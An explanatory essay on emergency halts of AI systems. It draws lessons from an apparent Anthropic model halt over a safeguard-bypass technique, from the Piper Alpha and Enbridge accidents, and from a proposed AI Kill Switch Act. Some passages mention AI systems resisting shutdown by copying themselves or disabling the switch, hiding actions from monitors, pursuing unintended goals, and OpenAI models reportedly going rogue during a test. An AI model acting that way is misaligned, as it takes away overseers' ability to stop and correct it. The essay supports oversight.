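Anthropic brought the models back in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, after a halt of almost three weeks. The large cloud platforms were to follow.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a program that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless coding requests than before, so the fix for one disputed false alarm raised the rate of false alarms on individual requests.

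It is still unclear whether the 12 June halt was a false halt. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and argued that Amazon's technique revealed nothing unique to Fable 5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

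They had no agreed trip level to settle the argument. A tank's designers decide in advance how high the fuel may rise, but Anthropic points out that developers and governments had no common standard for how serious a way around a model's safeguards must be before someone acts. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score each technique on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easy it is to use and to find. Such a score could speed up the next decision, provided the government accepts it and someone sets the level that triggers a halt.

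### Comparing the two halts

OpenAI was slow mainly because it didn't recognise the emergency. Anthropic knew which two models to stop, and no one has reported that either resisted. Its halt still took hours, and Anthropic needed Amazon to close a second route. Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI far more than Anthropic. Anthropic could have gained more from an agreed threshold, better information about its users and a prepared procedure with its cloud partners.

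The overlooked checkpoint shows that a capable company can miss a running model, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. Both halts also became public because they affected outsiders, whereas a successful pause on 27 June might have left no public record.

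## Why people with the power to stop hesitate

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June but saw no need to. Public investigations of two industrial accidents explain more fully why people who can stop a process let it continue.

### Piper Alpha: oil pumped towards a fire

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform that exploded and burned on the night of 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, fed their oil into the same pipeline to shore. They kept pumping after the first explosion, and some of their oil reached the fire.

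The Piper Alpha accident began when the night crew tried to avoid a shutdown. According to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, which draws on Lord Cullen's public inquiry, a pump on the platform stopped that evening, and all three platforms would have had to shut down without it. The crew started a standby pump, unaware that the day shift had removed its pressure relief valve. Fuel escaped and exploded at about 10 p.m.

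*Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) describes how oil from two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, made the fire worse. An emergency valve on Piper Alpha's oil line apparently failed to close tightly, so their oil flowed backwards onto the burning platform. The oil fed a fire around the gas pipelines, the first of which burst at about 10:20. Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00. Macleod and Richardson conclude that nobody could have emptied the gas lines in time, but that stopping the oil would probably have made a difference. They consider the platform doomed once the first gas line burst, so the managers of Claymore and Tartan had about 20 minutes to act before then.

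British law already required every offshore installation to have a registered manager in charge. But the crews on Claymore and Tartan, who could see the fire on Piper Alpha, didn't feel they had the authority to stop production without instructions from shore. The explosion had also cut their contact with Piper Alpha, and every procedure for dealing with the other platforms relied on being able to contact them.

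Claymore and Tartan would have lost production immediately if they had stopped. Whether stopping would help depended on a valve on another platform, which nobody on Claymore or Tartan could inspect. Tartan also belonged to a different company, Texaco, so its manager would have been giving up Texaco's production because of a fire on another company's platform.

The inquiry found the managers of both platforms "ill-prepared" for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. They had never considered what to do if one platform was disabled and had never practised together. According to Human Factors 101, the inquiry concluded that joint exercises would have prevented much of the misunderstanding, delay and indecision.

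On Piper Alpha, too, many people waited in the living quarters for instructions that never came, and searchers later recovered 81 bodies from that module. The 61 survivors had reached the sea by their own efforts. Fire and smoke also kept people inside by blocking many routes, but the inquiry concluded that staying meant certain death.

The payments company depends on a bank, a cloud provider and a model supplier, much as the three platforms depended on one another. Its emergency plan should specify what staff should do if one of them stops responding, because the lack of response may be part of the emergency.

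### Enbridge: seventeen hours of explanations

On 25 July 2010 an oil pipeline run by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan. The control room in Edmonton could remotely close valves on either side of the break, and did so within about a minute of a call reporting oil in a creek. But the call came more than 17 hours after the break. By then staff had restarted the pipeline twice, pumping in 683,436 gallons, or 81% of the spill. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put the cost of the cleanup at more than $767 million. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil.

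Staff thought the alarms came from column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe. A bubble looks much like a leak on a control-room display, because in both cases pressure is low and less oil comes out than goes in. Operators usually clear a bubble by pumping in more oil, but if the pipe is leaking, this spills more oil.

| Eastern time | What staff saw or heard | How they explained or handled it |
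|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | Pressure alarms during a planned shutdown, then a severe leak alarm | An analyst blamed a bubble, and the leak alarm cleared once the oil stopped flowing |
| 4:04 a.m. | First restart: repeated leak alarms and almost no pressure beyond Marshall | The line had drained and needed filling |
| About 5:00 a.m. | Oil going in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but only 71,062 gallons received | They stopped the line, and the analyst later said the oil was filling it |
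| 7:20 a.m. | Second restart: more leak alarms, still almost no pressure | They blamed a bubble again and stopped after 32 minutes |
| 10:16 a.m. | The next shift asks whether to send someone to look | A regional manager saw no need, because nobody had phoned to report oil |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas-utility worker phones to report oil in a creek | They closed the valves |

The regional manager also approved a third restart, which the phone call prevented.

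Several people suspected a leak. During the first restart, the operator told a colleague that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". After the second, he said that something felt wrong. The colleague, who ran the terminal at the far end, told investigators that he had suggested a leak to two shift leads and the analyst. The analyst dismissed the idea, and the colleague, who was busy, let it drop.

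NTSB investigators found that the operators had the final say on stopping the flow, "without the fear of repercussion from the company", but in practice everyone deferred to the analyst. His job was to judge whether a leak alarm was valid, but he also proposed a cause and a solution, and the on-call supervisor accepted both. The investigators compared this with a 1990 collision at Detroit's airport, where a captain had relied on his first officer's directions and taxied onto an active runway.

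Enbridge also had a written rule that staff must shut the line down if they couldn't resolve the alarms within ten minutes. The company set this limit after a large spill in 1991. Yet the first restart lasted 59 minutes, partly because a shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. At 396,000 gallons an hour, two ten-minute restarts would have pumped in about 132,000 gallons. Obeying the rule would therefore have cut the amount pumped during the restarts by roughly 80%, even if nobody had suspected a leak.

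The calls the regional manager expected had gone to 911. The first came at 9:25 p.m., when a resident reported a strong smell, and seven more followed over the next 14 hours. Firefighters looked for natural gas, found none and left. Dispatchers told later callers that the fire department had already investigated, and nobody contacted Enbridge.

Sending someone to look for a leak would have taken very little time. Enbridge had a maintenance shop in Marshall, and one of its staff confirmed the oil spill 24 minutes after the phone call. The pressure readings had pointed to the Marshall pumping station since the previous evening, and the pipe had broken 0.6 miles away.

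Waiting would also have been cheap. Enbridge put its lost revenue from the accident at $13.2 million, and the line stayed out of service until September, so a day's delay cost very roughly $0.2 million. If the restarts caused 81% of the cleanup bill, as they did of the spill, they added about $620 million to it. By the formula used earlier for the payments fleet, C/(C + L), waiting a day for an inspection was worthwhile if the chance of a leak was above about one in 3,000. If a day's delay had cost ten times as much, the threshold would still have been about one in 300. An operator who thinks a leak is one of two possibilities puts its chance far above both thresholds.

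### What held them back

Ambiguous evidence explains much of what happened at Enbridge, but less of what happened at Piper Alpha, where people could see the fire but doubted whether stopping would help. Enbridge also differed in that its pipeline was already stopped when the leak began to matter most, so staff only had to keep it stopped. They treated the restart as routine because it was scheduled. A payments company that has halted its fleet of agents for maintenance could make the same mistake if it restarts on schedule despite an unexplained alarm.

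Earlier false alarms probably contributed too. Few of the control-room staff had experienced a real rupture, but many had seen leak alarms during start-ups and shutdowns that turned out to be caused by bubbles. This is the cry-wolf effect from the alarm experiments. But Enbridge's records showed that leak alarms on this pipeline were rare, and the land around Marshall was too flat for a bubble to be likely. Staff relied on their experience of pipelines in general and didn't check this one's history.

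They also treated the lack of phone calls as evidence that the pipe was intact. This was weak evidence, because people who smelled oil called 911 instead of Enbridge. The payments company might similarly be reassured when no one complains, but suppliers who have received ten times what they were owed may be slow to report it.

On Claymore and Tartan, the people in charge expected an order from someone else. Enbridge's rules made it clear who could stop the line, but the operator deferred to the analyst's expertise. So even if a company writes down who may order a halt, that person may still ask an engineer for an opinion and follow it.

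The cost of stopping is a more plausible explanation for Piper Alpha, where the crew's first concern was to keep production going, than for Enbridge. The NTSB attributed the mistakes in Enbridge's control room to poor training, teamwork and procedures, and to a habit of breaking rules. It didn't list pressure to deliver oil among the causes.

Fear of blame has the weakest support in these two cases. The crews on Claymore and Tartan may have worried about the consequences of stopping without permission, but they may simply have thought the decision wasn't theirs. The staff at Enbridge mostly seem to have believed the explanation they were given. Accident reports also leave out the times when a worried operator stopped the line and no accident followed.

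### Remedies that Enbridge already had

Three common remedies for hesitation are written triggers for stopping, authority for the people closest to the process to stop it, and a promise not to punish them for doing so. Enbridge had all three in some form, so its accident is a useful test of these remedies.

The company's written shutdown rules were strict. Staff had ten minutes to rule out a leak if they saw one or two signs of it, and had to shut down immediately if they saw three or more. They saw at least three within minutes of the break, but they attributed them to one harmless cause, and some of the alarms cleared by themselves. The list of signs also left out two of the clearest ones during the restarts, the missing oil and the failure to build pressure. The company's separate procedures for operators and analysts also used different words for a valid alarm.

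The payments company can avoid some of this by making its triggers measurable and not letting anyone explain them away. It might, for example, require a halt whenever the bank's total differs from the ledger's by more than $50,000, whatever the reason. This rule will cause some needless halts, such as when the bank posts a batch late. Written procedures may also not suit an unfamiliar emergency. *Decision making in offshore emergencies*, a conference paper from Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, questions whether they are the solution, given that offshore managers face time pressure, ambiguous information and unclear goals. The best compromise is probably to require a halt whenever a listed trigger occurs, and to let staff halt for other reasons too.

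Giving more people the authority to halt would have helped on Claymore and Tartan, but it wasn't enough at Enbridge. The terminal operator was among the most suspicious, but he had to persuade other people. If he could have stopped the line himself and left others to argue for a restart, the second restart might have ended sooner or never begun.

The objection is that if many people can halt the fleet, so can the careless ones and anyone who steals a login. Suppose the payments company lets 200 employees halt the fleet, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a false halt through carelessness or a stolen login. The company would then average two false halts a year, costing $1 million in total. If wider authority lowers the chance of missing the year's one emergency from 10% to 1%, it saves $1.8 million, which is more than the false halts cost. At a 2% chance per employee, the false halts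 would cost $2 million, and the company would do better to keep the list short. It could also make each false halt less expensive by letting any of several managers restart the fleet quickly after checking that nothing is wrong. An attacker could still use the button to cause disruption, so the company should require a hardware key to press it and record who did.

A promise to protect people who stop work is hard to test. Enbridge's operators apparently had nothing to fear from stopping, and they restarted anyway. The promise may still have helped, since they might have been even slower to stop without it, but it can't help people who believe that nothing is wrong. Critics of such promises worry that staff will stop work carelessly if they face no consequences. The payments company could meet that objection by reviewing every false halt for causes it can fix, and disciplining only people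 who halted the fleet in bad faith. It should also charge the cost of a halt to a central budget. Otherwise the $500,000 will be charged to the team that halted the fleet, even if the policy protects that team from blame.

### Automatic trips, the burden of proof and drills

An automatic trip removes the hesitation, but it only postpones the decision if people can reset it without finding out why it tripped. The Marshall pumping station shut itself down within seconds when the pipe broke, as it was designed to. People restarted the line ten hours later.

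People also turn automatic systems off. Piper Alpha's fire pumps were designed to start by themselves, but staff switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, in case the pumps sucked one in. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time. They were on manual on the night of the fire, and nobody could get through the smoke to start them. Macleod and Richardson point out that a colleague's death in a pump is much easier to imagine than an unlikely fire. Other platforms used the override only when divers were close to the intake. The payments company could similarly limit any bypass of its gate to a named purpose and a few minutes.

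OpenAI's 30-minute rule shifts the burden of proof, so that staff must justify carrying on. Enbridge's older ten-minute rule did the same, but it failed because an expert's opinion counted as proof. The rule needs to state what evidence is good enough. For a pipeline, that might be matching volumes or a visual check of the pipe. For the payments company, it might be that a sample of 100 recent payments agrees with the original invoices, checked by someone who didn't build the agents. The drawbacks are that the fleet will stop for harmless anomalies that take longer than half an hour to explain, and that people under pressure may learn to produce justifications quickly.

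Regular drills have the clearest support from both investigations. The Piper Alpha inquiry blamed a lack of joint exercises for how the neighbouring platforms responded. At Enbridge, operators trained individually while instructors played the other roles, so operators, analysts and supervisors had never practised disagreeing with one another. Most of the operators interviewed had encountered leaks mainly in annual simulations. The NTSB recommended that Enbridge train its staff in teams twice a year. Some offshore companies also assess the people who would be in command. HSE's *The selection and training of offshore installation managers for crisis management* reports a survey of 38 companies on how they select and train these managers. A company's selection procedure doesn't show how its managers would perform in a fire.

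A drill is too simple if everyone knows it is about a leak, because nobody has to work out whether it is a leak or a bubble. The payments company should run some drills in which the evidence conflicts and a respected engineer wrongly insists that all is well. Others should be false alarms, so that staff don't learn to halt every time. These exercises take people away from other work, and a badly run one can stop real payments. Even so, they test the person who gives the order, the part of the system that fails most often in the earlier calculations.

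### Who may order a halt from outside?

Companies may hesitate for the same reasons as their staff. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where it is trivial to build, because shutting down disrupts their operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The main argument for letting a government give the order is that much of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

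US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a power on 23 July 2026, the week OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that sell access to AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing and that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The bill would require these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts or patterns of use.

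The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The definition includes:

- unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor;
- an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

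The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

The harm threshold is high for a payments fleet, which would have to send only wrong payments for more than eight hours to reach $100 million. The payments company wouldn't be covered because it doesn't sell access to AI, although its model supplier might be. The other three definitions would let the government act before anyone had been hurt. But all four exclude incidents during "structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. The government could argue that agents inside another company's servers were no longer part of a test. A court might agree, but a bill written in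 response to that attack should probably settle the question.

The bill doesn't require companies to test the halt regularly. After an order, the government would have to verify compliance by audit or inspection, so it wouldn't have to rely on the company's own dashboard. The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company that never tests its halt might discover a defect only when an order arrives, and on a literal reading, the 30 days would start then. Homeland Security would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, in which it could recommend drills.

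Rep. Ted Lieu said that the government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). In August he urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, but it was still in committee in mid-September and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January.

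Some doubts are about whether a halt would work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that capable models may resist by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that the idea of a single switch is too simple because so many connected technologies are involved. The bill partly addresses Baker's objection by requiring officials to consider slowing a model down, restricting one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. But the bill's orders go to the company that operates the model, so they wouldn't reach a data-centre owner or a network provider, even if only one of those could stop the incident.

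Feldgoise and colleagues link to three other American initiatives: Senate bill 5417, a House bill from Representative Tom Kean, and an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom issued on 18 September 2026 to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. They note that some current proposals would let officials order a halt, while others would only require companies to be able to carry one out.

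The European Union's AI Act takes the second approach. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The article doesn't require those people to practise using it. The requirement was originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to 16 months.

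Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley suggested to Hall a way for governments to stop AI systems without giving an order. Each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working without it. This is another expiring permission, renewed by a government. The scheme would work even if the company refused to cooperate, but a mistaken official, a failed connection or an attacker could stop every chip that depended on the message, including those running hospitals' systems.

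Orders from outside are also slow. Under the House bill, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing one, and the payments fleet would lose $1 million every five minutes during the consultation. A government order can deal with a company that refuses to stop, but staff who expect one may wait for it, as the crews of Claymore and Tartan waited for instructions from shore.
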